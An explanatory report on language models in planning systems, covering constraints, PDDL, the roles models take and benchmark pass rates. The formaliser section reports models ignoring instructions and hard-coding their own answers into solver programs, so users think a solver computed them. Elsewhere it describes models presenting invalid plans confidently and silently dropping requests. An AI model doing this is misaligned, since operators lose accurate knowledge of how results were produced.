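# Language models in real-world planning systems: constraints, preferences and the conditions for trust

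## What does a language model do inside a planning system?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding actions that lead from the current situation to a desired one. Its traditional users are specialists in fields such as robotics, logistics and manufacturing. Developers have recently begun to add language models to planning software. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that learned from large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. The resulting systems plan trips, staff shifts, deliveries, industrial processes and robot tasks. In some of them the model writes the whole plan, while in others it only translates a request into a form that older software can process. The model's mistakes have different consequences in each case, so anyone judging such a system has to know what the model does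 in it.

### Plans, goals and constraints

A plan is a set or sequence of actions, with times and resources, meant to reach a goal. The goal describes the result the plan should achieve, such as every patient visited or every parcel delivered. A hard constraint is a condition a plan must meet to be acceptable, such as a legal limit on working hours. A preference, also called a soft constraint, makes one acceptable plan better than another. *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a manager drawing up a work schedule, where it is a hard constraint that a worker can take only one shift at a time and a preference that people get two consecutive days off.

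The distinction is older than language models. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, defined a soft constraint as a condition the user would prefer to satisfy but will give up if it takes too many resources or conflicts with something else. A plan that leaves a preference unmet can therefore still be correct.

An implicit constraint is a condition that the request doesn't state and the planner must discover, such as a museum being closed on Monday. A valid plan reaches the goal and breaks no hard constraint, stated or implicit. Most software can't fully apply this standard, because a program can test a plan only against the conditions somebody has given it.

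For example, a home-care service might have two nurses, A and B, and the goal of visiting four patients in one day. P1 and P3 need 90 minutes each, P2 and P4 need 60 each, and travel takes no time. The hard constraints are that only A is qualified to treat P3 and that neither nurse may work more than 210 minutes. P1 and P2 would both like A, but these are preferences. Assigning P1, P2 and P3 to A would take 90 + 60 + 90 = 240 minutes, which is 30 over the limit. Since A must treat P3, either P1 or P2 must accept B.

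| Nurse A | Nurse B | Valid? | Preferences honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, P2, P3 (240 min) | P4 (60 min) | No: A exceeds 210 minutes | P1 and P2 |
| P1, P3 (180 min) | P2, P4 (120 min) | Yes | P1 only |
| P2, P3 (150 min) | P1, P4 (150 min) | Yes | P2 only |

The first valid plan gives A an hour more work than B and the second splits the day evenly, but nothing in the request settles which is better. (There is a variant of the second in which A also takes P4. She then works exactly 210 minutes, which the limit permits.)

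Soundness and completeness describe how far a planning program's output can be trusted. A planner is sound if it produces only valid plans, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. It can have one property without the other. A program that refused every request would be sound but useless to the nurses, while one that printed every possible allocation, including the 240-minute day, would be complete but not sound. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that a language model that writes plans guarantees neither. They dealt with soundness by checking every plan with a separate validation program and discarding those that failed. This doesn't make the system complete, because a validator cannot supply the two good allocations if the model misses them.

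### What a classical planner needs

A solver is a program that searches for a solution to a formally stated problem. If the solver is complete, it can also prove that no solution exists. Classical planners are solvers for planning problems. They take formal input rather than requests in English, and most use the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a notation that Drew McDermott and colleagues first developed in 1998 for an international competition between planners.

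A PDDL problem comes in two files. The domain file holds whatever is common to all problems of a kind: the types of object, the relations that can hold between them, and the available actions. The task file holds the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. For the nurses, the domain file needs a single action:

```
(:action visit
  :parameters   (?n - nurse ?p - patient)
  :precondition (and (waiting ?p)
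                     (qualified ?n ?p)
                     (<= (+ (worked ?n) (minutes ?p)) 210))
  :effect       (and (not (waiting ?p))
                     (visited-by ?n ?p)
                     (increase (worked ?n) (minutes ?p))))
```

The terms with question marks are blanks that the planner fills with a nurse and a patient. The precondition lists what must be true before the visit: the patient is still waiting, the nurse is qualified for that patient, and the minutes she has already worked plus the length of this visit total no more than 210. The effect lists what changes: the patient stops waiting, the system records who came, and the nurse's total goes up. The arithmetic depends on a later version of the language, which Fox and Long described in *PDDL2.1* after the 2002 competition challenged planners to handle time and numeric resources.

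*LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) defines what the planner then looks for in the standard way, as a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, …, aₙ such that the preconditions of a₁ hold in the initial state, the preconditions of a₂ hold in the state that a₁ produces, and so on, with the goal true after aₙ. Suppose the planner has sent A to P1 and P3, so her total is 180 minutes. Sending her to P2 as well would require 180 + 60 to be at most 210, which is false, so that action is not available and the planner has to try B. No valid plan for this problem can include the 240-minute day, even if many patients ask for it.

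The limit in the example is a rule, since a nurse could physically work longer. Gerevini and Long's version of the language lets the domain file contain constraints that every valid plan must respect even though they are not physical limits, such as legal constraints and operating procedures. A plan can violate a preference and still be valid, but each violation adds a penalty to the plan's score, and lower scores are better. If the service sets the penalty at 3 for disappointing P1 and 1 for disappointing P2, the plan that gives P1 to A scores 1 and the plan that gives P2 to A scores 3, so the planner returns the first. With equal penalties, the two plans tie. Someone has to supply the penalties because the planner cannot work them out.

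### Why operators want language models

Writing all of this takes an expert. A dispatcher at the home-care service is more likely to say something like "give A her regulars if you can, and don't let anyone run over". That request contains no visit lengths, qualifications or figure for the limit, and nothing in the domain file corresponds to "regulars". More generally, Lee and colleagues write that traditional planners require specialised languages and detailed specifications, while ordinary users have partial expectations and want to relax or reorder their conditions as they go. Penalties are difficult for users too. Earlier systems let them set numeric weights, but Lee and colleagues report that people found it hard to tell which number meant what.

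Users also need expertise when planning fails. *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) deals with factories whose machines can be rearranged for new products. When a request is impossible, the solver returns a set of conflicting constraints. This set identifies the problem exactly, but a non-specialist will struggle to work out how to fix it.

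A language model is attractive mainly because it accepts the dispatcher's sentence as written, and less because it searches for plans better than a classical planner. Corrêa and colleagues found that the strongest model they tested outperformed prize-winning classical planners on a set of competition-style tasks, which overturns the claim, common a few years ago, that language models cannot plan. But the models in that experiment received finished PDDL files, so an expert had already formalised the problems. The classical planners also typically solved their tasks in seconds on one processor core, while the models needed clusters of specialised hardware. An operator who already has a good formal model of its problem has little reason to replace the planner.

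A planning system that uses a language model still needs an expert. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) keeps a human specialist, mainly to build the domain model once and maintain it when requirements change. The language model then handles the goals that users bring.

### Four jobs, and how each goes wrong

A language model can do four jobs in a planning system: write the plan, translate the request for a solver, judge or repair plans, and talk with the user about what they want. It may do several of them in one system. This division is useful to operators because it groups the work by the kind of failure to expect. Published classifications differ a little from one another. *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026) separates models that plan on their own from models that assist a traditional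 planner, as translators or as critics. Tantakoun and colleagues also include systems in which the model only supplies hints that guide a planner's search.

**Writing the plan.** The model reads the request and returns the plan itself, with no solver involved. It typically fails by returning an invalid plan in good prose. In the nurse example, this would be the first row of the table, perhaps with a sentence saying that every patient has the nurse they asked for. Lee and colleagues warn that such fluent, confident answers can hide their errors. Anyone can add up the minutes for four visits, but few people will do so for several hundred. The model may also leave out P4, or report that the day cannot be staffed when two good plans exist, which is a failure of completeness.

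**Translating the request.** The model writes the formal problem, a step called formalisation, and a solver finds the plan. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) explains that this arrangement is appealing because it separates two difficult problems, interpreting the language and solving the problem once a correct formal version exists. But if the formal version is wrong, the plan can be invalid even when the solver works correctly. Suppose the model leaves out the rule that only A may treat P3. The solver will then give P1 and P2 to A and P3 and P4 to B. Each nurse works 150 minutes and both preferences are met, so this plan looks better than any valid one, but it sends an unqualified nurse to P3.

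Errors of this kind pass the usual software tests because the file is well formed. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which most of the PDDL that models wrote was grammatical, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of it had the right meaning. *As You Wish* (2026), which concerns missions for farm robots, reports that in an earlier design a single model could ensure that a mission file was syntactically correct, but not that it matched what the user intended. Some requests have no correct translation. If P4 asks for a nurse who speaks Polish and the domain file has no entry for languages, the model should report the gap, but it may drop the request without comment.

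A language model used as a translator can also do the solver's work itself. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, examined 2,000 attempts by three models that write out their reasoning before they write a program. In 85% of the attempts, the model tried out values for the answer in its reasoning, despite instructions to leave that to the program. This usually only wasted effort, because the program then searched from scratch. But 9% of the programs that ran contained some or all of the answer from the reasoning, and a few simply printed it. When the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed its answer was correct, compared with 32% of the 84 that searched independently. A dispatcher who received an answer copied this way would believe that a solver had computed it.

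**Judging or repairing plans.** A checker, which some authors call a verifier or a critic, tests a finished plan against constraints and can be an ordinary program. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes a robot that stacks blocks using plans from GPT-4. A symbolic validator approves a plan only if it follows the domain rules and reaches the goal. The robot executes only approved plans, however often GPT-4 produces invalid ones.

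When a language model does the checking, that assurance is gone. The model may accept the 240-minute day, or it may reject the allocation in which A works exactly 210 minutes because it has read "no more than 210" as "less than 210". *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) treats the balance between these errors as a choice that depends on the use, since exploratory work can tolerate an occasional invalid plan to avoid missing good ones. A home-care service cannot, because accepting an invalid plan breaks a rule, while rejecting a valid one removes one option among several. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) raises the more basic doubt that a judge may be unable to solve the task itself, and so unable to recognise a correct answer, unless it is demonstrably better than the model it judges.

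Repair can fail less obviously, when a change resolves the conflict but also defeats the purpose of the request. In one test of the factory system by Vieira da Silva and colleagues, a request to move and drill a part was impossible as stated, and the model had to propose a correction. In two of five runs, it set the part's destination to the station where the part already was. This made the request consistent, but the planner then dropped the transport step the user wanted. The system applies a change only after a person approves it, so this safeguard works only if that person notices the problem.

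**Talking with the user.** People often don't know what they want from a plan until they see what they would have to give up. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), the language model classifies the user's question, translates its subject into formal terms and suggests further questions. A separate program computes the explanation, and the model puts it into words. A dispatcher might ask why P2 cannot have A too, learn that P3 must stay with A and that the three visits would take 240 minutes, and only then decide whose wish matters more.

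The model may misrepresent what the user wants, and every later step inherits the error. It may never prompt the user to say whether P1 has a stronger reason than P2 for wanting a familiar nurse. It may also confuse hard constraints with preferences. If it records A's qualification for P3 as a preference, B may end up treating P3. If it records P1's and P2's wishes as hard constraints, A must take P1, P2 and P3. A complete solver will then correctly prove that no plan meets the recorded constraints, and the service might cancel a visit that it could have made. U-Define reduces this risk by having users mark each condition as hard or soft themselves.

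## How often do current models produce a plan that meets every requirement?

Published success rates differ widely, and much of the difference comes from how old the models were, what information they received and what counted as a success. On problems written in PDDL, one language model has solved more tasks than the best classical planner it was compared with. On travel requests in ordinary language, the best model in January 2026 got about one plan in three entirely right, while the best result two years earlier was below one in a hundred. The definition of success matters most to an operator, because a model can satisfy nearly every individual requirement and still produce mostly invalid plans.

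### Formal tasks

The best evidence that language models can plan comes from Corrêa and colleagues. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each, to reduce the risk that the answers were in a model's training data. Many of the tasks are large. The new block-stacking problems have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, a common older benchmark. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it couldn't use another program to do the search. A plan counted only if the validation program, VAL, accepted it. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task.

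Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three classical planners, solved 234, and GPT-5 solved 205. With only one attempt per task, Gemini's eleven-task lead over Scorpion Maidu is too small to establish that it is the better planner. Results also differed widely between domains, which the totals do not show.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled | Best classical planner in that domain |
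|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 34 | 31 | 29 |
| Childsnack (serving children with allergies) | 44 | 40 | 31 |
| Floortile (robots painting tiles) | 25 | 18 | 21 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 36 | 35 | 45 |
| Rovers (sharing out survey work) | 16 | 15 | 34 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes in a grid) | 15 | 14 | 22 |
| Spanner (collecting tools in order) | 45 | 44 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 30 | 34 | 33 |
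| Total | 245 | 231 | 253 |

Gemini did best where the same short pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack and Spanner. It fell furthest behind the classical planners in Rovers, where several vehicles have to divide up sampling, photography and data transmission. There it solved fewer than half as many tasks as the best planner. The last column adds up to 253 because different planners did best in different domains, so someone who knew which of the three to use in each domain would have solved more tasks than Gemini.

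To test how far the models depended on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every action, relation and object name with a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner. The number of tasks solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only to 231, but GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152 and DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised a well-known puzzle, such as Sokoban, from its structure alone. This happened in four of the eight domains. Recognition is unlikely to explain Gemini's whole result, though, since it lost seven tasks in those four domains and seven in the others.

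The models also have the disadvantage of needing far more computing resources. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics-processor memory to run, and Corrêa and colleagues call the difference in resources decisive for practical use, even where a model solves as many tasks.

They also counted any valid plan as a success, however long or wasteful. Finding the shortest plan is harder, and they say classical planners still have a clear advantage there. Their tests also left out timing and numeric quantities. The 210-minute limit on the two nurses is a numeric constraint, so the tests don't cover even that small example.

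### TravelPlanner and its odd rules

Travel planning became the usual practical test because most people can do it and because it combines stated wishes with facts that the planner must look up. Later benchmarks followed the pattern of *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days and six tools for searching nearly four million records, including flights, restaurants and hotels. For every request, graduate students wrote a plan that passed all the checks, so each request has at least one solution.

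A plan has to satisfy two groups of conditions. Xie and colleagues call the user's stated requirements, such as a budget, a type of room or no flights, "hard constraints". Their eight "commonsense constraints" are mostly implicit. For example, the plan may use only places in the database and must respect a hotel's minimum stay. Both groups are hard constraints as this report uses the term, because a plan fails if it breaks any one of them.

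In the first tests, GPT-4-Turbo met every requirement on only 0.6% of the 1,000 requests when it had to search for information and then plan. The other four models scored zero, as did a simple program that tried to minimise cost. When Xie and colleagues removed the search step and gave GPT-4-Turbo the information it needed, it reached 4.4%, so missing information explained only part of the failure. Later reasoning models did somewhat better. In *Mind the Gap to Trustworthy LLM Agents*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues review travel benchmarks and list OpenAI's o1-preview at 10% when it received the information and wrote the plan directly.

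Some of those failures reflect the scoring more than the models. Zhang, Goh and colleagues (2024) objected in *Planning with Multi-Constraints via Collaborative Language Agents* that a plan fails if the traveller eats at the same restaurant twice or has a meal at an airport, though reasonable people do both. They tested three-day trips with and without a hint that explained these rules. The hint raised the success rate of their own system, which divides the work among several GPT-4 agents, from 22.4% to 42.7%. A plain GPT-4 agent that alternated between reasoning and searching rose from 0.65% to 2.9%. The unstated rules thus accounted for a large part of the better system's failures, but explaining them did little for the weaker one.

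TravelPlanner's early scores are now mainly of historical interest. Older models also did badly on formal tasks. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5, which Xie and colleagues had also tested, solved none of the 360 tasks, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved only 20. The 0.6% and Gemini's 245 therefore come from models of different years as well as from different tasks.

### DeepPlanning and the recent scores

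A more recent practical benchmark, *DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), comes from Alibaba's Qwen team, which also develops language models. It has 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. A travel task comes with nine search tools and about 7,700 records, and the model must return a schedule accurate to the minute, with itemised costs. One sample answer plans a two-day trip from Hefei to Nanjing for three people, at a total of 2,923 yuan. To get that total right, the model had to multiply train fares by three but taxi fares by one, because all three people fit in one taxi.

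The researchers started each task with a basic trip, added personal requirements such as a flight after seven in the morning, and then added obstacles that only a search would reveal, such as a closed attraction or a flight with too few seats. They adjusted the database until exactly one best solution remained. A language model then turned the result into a conversational request, and human experts checked it.

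A language model first converts the travel plan into a fixed format, and ordinary code then scores it. The commonsense score covers eight dimensions, including opening hours, feasible timing and correct arithmetic. A plan earns an eighth of this score for each dimension in which it passes every check. The personalised score is 1 if the plan meets all the user's stated requirements and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two. A plan counts as fully correct only if its commonsense and personalised scores are both perfect.

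In the January 2026 paper, GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort got 35.0% of its travel plans fully correct, the highest score. Nine of the sixteen reasoning models scored below 5%. In March, Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard added Claude Opus 4.6, which reached 61.5%. The figures below are percentages averaged over four runs of each travel task.

| Model | Commonsense | Personalised | Composite | Fully correct |
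|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning effort | 88.5 | 83.3 | 85.8 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, reasoning on | 79.3 | 70.9 | 75.1 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 78.7 | 65.9 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 54.3 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 0.4 |

The share of correct plans nearly tripled from one version of Claude Opus to the next. GPT-5.2 was almost useless for this work with its reasoning switched off, so a score applies only to a model in a particular setting. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 scored 35.0% on travel tasks, but it made about 224 tool calls per task.

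The models rank differently on the shopping tasks. In these, the model has to fill a basket that meets every requirement at the lowest price, which may mean choosing a more expensive item to qualify for a coupon. On the March leaderboard, Opus 4.6 filled 56.2% of baskets correctly, behind GPT-5.2 at 61.4% and the smaller Gemini 3 Flash at 61.6%. The March version of the benchmark also corrected wrong answers in some shopping tasks. GPT-5.2 had scored 54.2% before the revision, so errors in a benchmark can change a score by several points. The travel tasks did not change, so the January and March travel scores are comparable.

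The 61.5% dates from early March 2026, and given the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, later models may well exceed it.

That figure and Gemini's 68% on the PDDL tasks do not show that the two kinds of planning are about equally hard. Competition tasks range from trivial to extremely difficult, so a score on them is useful for ranking planners but gives an operator little idea of how often one will succeed in daily work. A PDDL file also gives the model every object, every rule and the exact goal, whereas a model planning a trip has to find out which facts matter and then keep time, place and money consistent over several days. Zhang and colleagues examined failed runs by Opus 4.5 and found that breakdowns in this overall consistency were the most common fault.

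### Why a high score can hide invalid plans

GPT-5.2 has a higher composite score than Opus 4.6 but produces far fewer correct plans. This can happen because a model can satisfy most constraints overall and still break at least one in many plans. A constraint-level score is the share of individual constraints satisfied across all plans, while a full-plan pass rate is the share of plans that satisfy every constraint. Operators need the full-plan pass rate because a rota that breaks one rule on working hours is illegal even if it follows all the others.

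Suppose a plan has n constraints and the model satisfies each with probability p. If failures are independent, the plan is valid with probability pⁿ. With 20 constraints at 95% each, that is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A weekly rota with 200 constraints would be valid only about 13% of the time, even if the model satisfied each constraint 99% of the time. For 95% of plans with 20 constraints to be valid, the model could break each constraint at most about once in 390 attempts.

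Real failures are seldom independent, and the share of plans that meet every requirement depends heavily on how the failures are distributed across plans. For example, if 100 plans have 20 constraints each and the constraint-level score is 95%, 100 of the 2,000 checks fail.

| How the 100 failures fall | Valid plans out of 100 |
|---|---|
| One in every plan | 0 |
| Independently | about 36 |
| All in the same five plans | 95 |

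So the same 95% can mean anything from no valid plans to 95 of them. In general, if n constraints each have pass rate p, the full-plan pass rate is at most p and at least 1 − n(1 − p), or zero if that is negative.

In TravelPlanner, Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, when given all the information, satisfied 80.6% of the commonsense constraints, but only 15.2% of its plans satisfied all eight. If the constraints were independent and each was met 80.6% of the time, about 18% of plans (0.806⁸) would pass. That estimate is too high because the eight rates were far from equal. The model never repeated an attraction, but it respected hotels' minimum stays only about a third of the time, which limited how many plans could pass all eight. Multiplying the separate rates at each of the three difficulty levels gives about 13%, 8% and 14%, or 12% on average. The measured 15.2% is a little higher,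 which suggests that failures tended to occur in the same plans.

The same calculation shows a much larger difference between the two leading models on DeepPlanning. If all eight commonsense dimensions had equal pass rates and every failure were independent, GPT-5.2 would get about 31% of its travel plans fully right and Opus 4.6 about 24%. GPT-5.2 actually got 35.0% fully right, which is close to its estimate, while Opus 4.6 got 61.5%, far above its estimate.

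Going by the published averages, GPT-5.2 failed about 92 commonsense dimensions per 100 plans and Opus 4.6 about 111. GPT-5.2's failures were spread over 65 plans, an average of 1.4 per faulty plan, while Opus 4.6's fell in only 38 or 39 plans, an average of 2.9. Nearly half of GPT-5.2's plans (83.3% minus 35.0%, or 48.3%) gave travellers everything they had asked for and failed only on feasibility or common sense. For Opus 4.6 that share was 18.8%.

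The averages don't explain why Opus 4.6's failures cluster. A few runs that failed completely would produce this pattern, as would a few tasks that were much too hard for the model. Whatever the cause, clustering is probably good for an operator, because more plans are usable as they stand and a reviewer is more likely to notice a plan with three errors than a plan with one.

### Do newer models and tools help?

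Scores on DeepPlanning rose quickly from one model version to the next, but Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much less progress in *TravelEval*. They wrote 1,150 requests for trips among ten Chinese cities and scored the models' plans on 22 measures, from invented attractions to wasted travel time. GPT-4o did better than the smaller GPT-4o mini in nearly every respect. GPT-5-chat was only marginally better than GPT-4o and came first in none of the six groups of measures.

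The difference in setting probably explains most of the disagreement. GPT-5-chat is a conversational model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, and DeepPlanning shows how much this lowers performance. The models in the main comparison also worked without tools, which Chen and colleagues consider one reason they controlled costs poorly. No model stayed within budget on even 40% of requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best overall, did so on 31.1%. A conventional program that prioritized the budget did so on 92.2%, so most of the budgets were achievable.

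Chen and colleagues also tried more elaborate prompts, which asked the models to reason step by step, to alternate reasoning with actions, or to criticise and revise their own plans. None of these consistently improved on asking for a plan directly.

Access to tools looks more promising. An agent built on Claude Code that could call tools kept within budget on 57.0% of requests. Chen and colleagues describe this result as preliminary. The agent also ran on version 4.6 of the underlying model, while the main comparison used 4.5, so the newer model may explain some of the gain. The agent met 81% of budgets at medium difficulty but only 28% on the hard requests, which combine several preferences and sometimes a deliberately tight budget. It did slightly worse than the model without tools on timing, geography and the quality of the visit.

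Newer models may be more consistent than older ones even where their average results are similar. When Chen and colleagues added the first preferences to otherwise identical requests, the share of invented attractions in GPT-4o mini's plans rose from 2.0% to 17.9%. For GPT-5-chat, it rose from 1.3% to 1.4%, and reached 4.0% on the hardest version. The two models used different prompting methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the newer model.

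### What the scores leave out

None of these benchmarks covers staff rotas, deliveries under labour law or a production line. Transport and Rovers resemble logistics, but an expert had already written the formal model for each. A home-care service can't estimate its pass rate from a travel leaderboard, because the rate depends on how many constraints its plans contain and how evenly the model handles them.

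The requests are also tidier than real ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assembled DeepPlanning's requests from lists of constraints, so they may not resemble what travellers write. They also acknowledge that each task is a single request, which gives the model no chance to ask a question. Of the ten travel benchmarks in the review by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, only two use requests written by people. In both, open-ended wishes such as "local dishes" lowered performance considerably. Only one of the ten benchmarks tests whether a model can revise a plan after a disruption.

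TravelPlanner and DeepPlanning contain only requests that have a solution. This makes scoring fair, but neither benchmark measures whether a model recognises an impossible request. A model that always produces a plan, even when no valid one exists, could still score well on both, whereas a dispatcher with too few qualified nurses needs the system to report the shortage.

A full-plan pass rate counts all failures equally. In DeepPlanning, a plan with too little variety among its restaurants fails, as does one with a train that leaves before the traveller arrives. The rate also doesn't show differences among the plans that pass. Zhang, Ye and colleagues found that some high-scoring systems produced itineraries that were technically valid but unrealistic, with poor coherence in time and place.

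Averages over repeated runs also don't show whether the same tasks fail each time. Opus 4.6's 61.5% could mean that it always succeeds on about three-fifths of the tasks and always fails on the rest, or that it succeeds on any given task about three times in five. In the first case, an operator could learn which requests not to give the model. In the second, every plan would need checking, but running the model again after a failure would often produce a successful plan, provided there was a way to tell which plans had failed.

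## Why do models break constraints?

A pass rate measures how often plans succeed, but an operator who wants fewer failures also needs to know their cause. If a model doesn't follow rules in the prompt, clearer prompts or further training might help. If it lacked the information that a museum closes on Mondays, it needs access to the opening hours or an instruction to check them. Researchers have studied both explanations and three others: models may fail to account for how one choice affects the rest of a plan, misjudge what is possible, or handle constraints badly when they are added late. A single failed plan can involve several of these causes. The evidence ranges from measurements on small open models to hand-labelled failures of a leading commercial one.

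### Stated constraints with too little influence

Perhaps the model reads a rule but the rule barely affects what it writes. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing the Barriers of Language Agents in Planning*, tested this idea. Several of them had also built TravelPlanner. Their method, permutation feature importance, blanks out one part of the prompt and measures how much less likely the model becomes to write the same plan. For part i of the prompt and word yⱼ of the plan, the attribution score is

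S = P(yⱼ | full prompt, plan so far) − P(yⱼ | prompt without part i, plan so far)

Suppose a model has given P1 and P3 to nurse A and is about to name a nurse for P2. If it would write "B" with probability 0.9 when the prompt contains the 210-minute limit and 0.6 when it doesn't, the limit scores 0.3 for that word. A score near zero means the limit made almost no difference.

Xie and colleagues computed these scores for open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families. On block-stacking problems, they blanked out the rules for each action. On TravelPlanner, they blanked out facts about the items the model had chosen, such as prices, to see whether those facts had influenced the choice. On a scale where 100 means one part of the prompt dominated the plan, constraints scored below 25 for every model. The influence was also poorly targeted. In Llama 3.1 70B, the rule about unstacking blocks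 had almost no effect on the model's decisions to unstack one, and among the travel facts only cuisine had much influence. As plans grew longer, the user's question lost influence and success rates fell.

A low attribution score doesn't prove that weak influence caused the failures. A model may have learned a rule in training, so that deleting it from the prompt changes nothing. This happened in the same study. After extra training on solved problems, the small Qwen2-7B model solved 45.4% of the block-stacking problems whether or not its prompt included the rules. The score also takes the earlier part of the plan as given, and that part may already reflect the rule. Longer plans would fail more often even if the question's influence didn't fade, because they contain more opportunities for error.

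A more direct test is to remove the rules and count correct plans. Without the rules, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 38.8% to 9.8%, so its success depended heavily on them despite their low score. Two smaller models solved under 4% of the problems with or without the rules, too few to show much about the rules' effect. Xie and colleagues also gave models a human-written summary of TravelPlanner's rules. Across 180 requests, Llama 3.1 70B's share of fully correct plans rose from 2.2% to 6.1%, or seven more plans, and GPT-4o's rose from 7.8% to 8.3%, or one more plan.

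This is suggestive evidence that models from 2024 used written constraints unevenly. Xie and colleagues couldn't compute attribution scores for OpenAI's models because the company's interface doesn't give enough control over the output. The finding also may not hold for current frontier models.

### Facts that the model misses or ignores

Evidence about implicit constraints comes from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5 with reasoning on. Zhang and colleagues labelled the errors in 140 of its failed DeepPlanning runs, 80 on travel tasks and 60 on shopping tasks. In some runs, the model never requested a fact it needed. It often failed to look up travel times, which requires finding the coordinates of both places and then requesting the route between them. The benchmark's two-day sample trip to Nanjing includes ten journeys within the city. The more attractions a request involved, the more likely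 the model was to skip these searches.

Models can include closed attractions in a plan in the same way. One of the benchmark's tools recommends popular attractions with a short description, while a separate tool gives opening hours. A model that chooses from the recommendations without using the second tool can easily schedule a museum visit for a day when the museum is closed.

But looking up a fact doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, the model tried to book a flight for four people when only two tickets were left. They class this as a reasoning failure because the model had the correct information. They counted 86 such violations of implicit constraints in the 80 travel runs and 21 in the shopping runs. The model also sometimes miscopied a fact it had retrieved correctly, for example by listing a price of 100 yuan as 150.

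Searching more is only part of the remedy. Models that made more tool calls generally scored higher on the travel tasks, but when Opus 4.5 had reasoning switched on, its calls per task fell from 79.5 to 72.9 while its composite score rose from 63.1 to 75.1.

This is good evidence that a capable model makes these mistakes, since it comes from inspecting actual failures. But we can infer little from it about how common they are in ordinary use, because the tasks contain planted obstacles and Zhang and colleagues examined failed runs by only one model.

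### Choices that affect one another

The most common errors in the same analysis concerned the plan as a whole, with 101 in the travel runs and 52 in the shopping runs. Some travel plans had activities that overlapped or days that didn't connect. In shopping, the model often missed the cheapest combination of items and coupons. If a coupon takes 200 yuan off a basket of at least 1,200, a basket priced at 1,210 yuan costs 1,010, which is 180 less than one priced at 1,190. A model can't find this saving by comparing single items, because the discount depends on the basket's total.

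An invented example, based on the times in the Nanjing sample trip, shows how one change can affect the rest of a plan. Three travellers intend to take the 17:48 train home. The model finds only two seats left, switches them to a 16:30 train and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged.

1. The travellers now reach the station at 16:23, seven minutes before departure. The sample plan allows 30 minutes for security and boarding, so they should arrive at 16:00.
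2. The ride to the station takes 23 minutes, so they must leave their last stop, the Lion Bridge pedestrian street, at 15:37. This cuts the visit to 100 minutes. If the database sets a minimum of two hours, the visit has to start 20 minutes earlier.
3. Lunch can shrink from 70 minutes to 60, the shortest the benchmark permits, which recovers ten minutes.
4. The other ten have to come from the museum visit that morning.

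| Activity | Original plan | Only the train changed | Whole day revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanjing Museum | 09:00–12:30 | 09:00–12:30 | 09:00–12:20 |
| Lunch | 12:35–13:45 | 12:35–13:45 | 12:25–13:25 |
| Lion Bridge | 13:57–16:00 | 13:57–16:00 | 13:37–15:37 |
| Arrival at the station | 16:23 | 16:23 | 16:00 |
| Train departs | 17:48 | 16:30 | 16:30 |

Each line in the third column looks reasonable by itself. The model has to compare the lines to find the fault, and go back as far as the morning to repair it. If the new train has a different fare, the model also has to recalculate the budget.

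Zhang and colleagues conclude that models still lack reliable ways to check a whole plan and backtrack. This is plausible, but the labels describe errors in finished plans, so they don't show whether the model skipped the check or made it and missed the problem. The category is also broad, since it includes choosing the same type of restaurant too often, which a model could avoid without backtracking. Scores fell as trips lengthened from two days to seven, which gives the conclusion some indirect support. So does the higher score of GPT-5.2, which worked step by step and took nearly ten times as many turns as GPT-5.1, although the two models may differ in other ways.

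### Judging an action and judging what is possible

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, argue that planning draws on two abilities and that only one improves as models grow. They tested open models on ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions about planning problems, divided equally among eight types. Some questions concern single steps, such as which actions are available now or what an action would change, while others concern all possible sequences of actions, such as whether a fact can ever become true.

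The nurse example contains both kinds. Once A has worked 180 minutes, the model needs only one addition to check whether she can take a 60-minute visit. But to show that no allocation gives both P1 and P2 their preferred nurse, it has to rule out every possible allocation.

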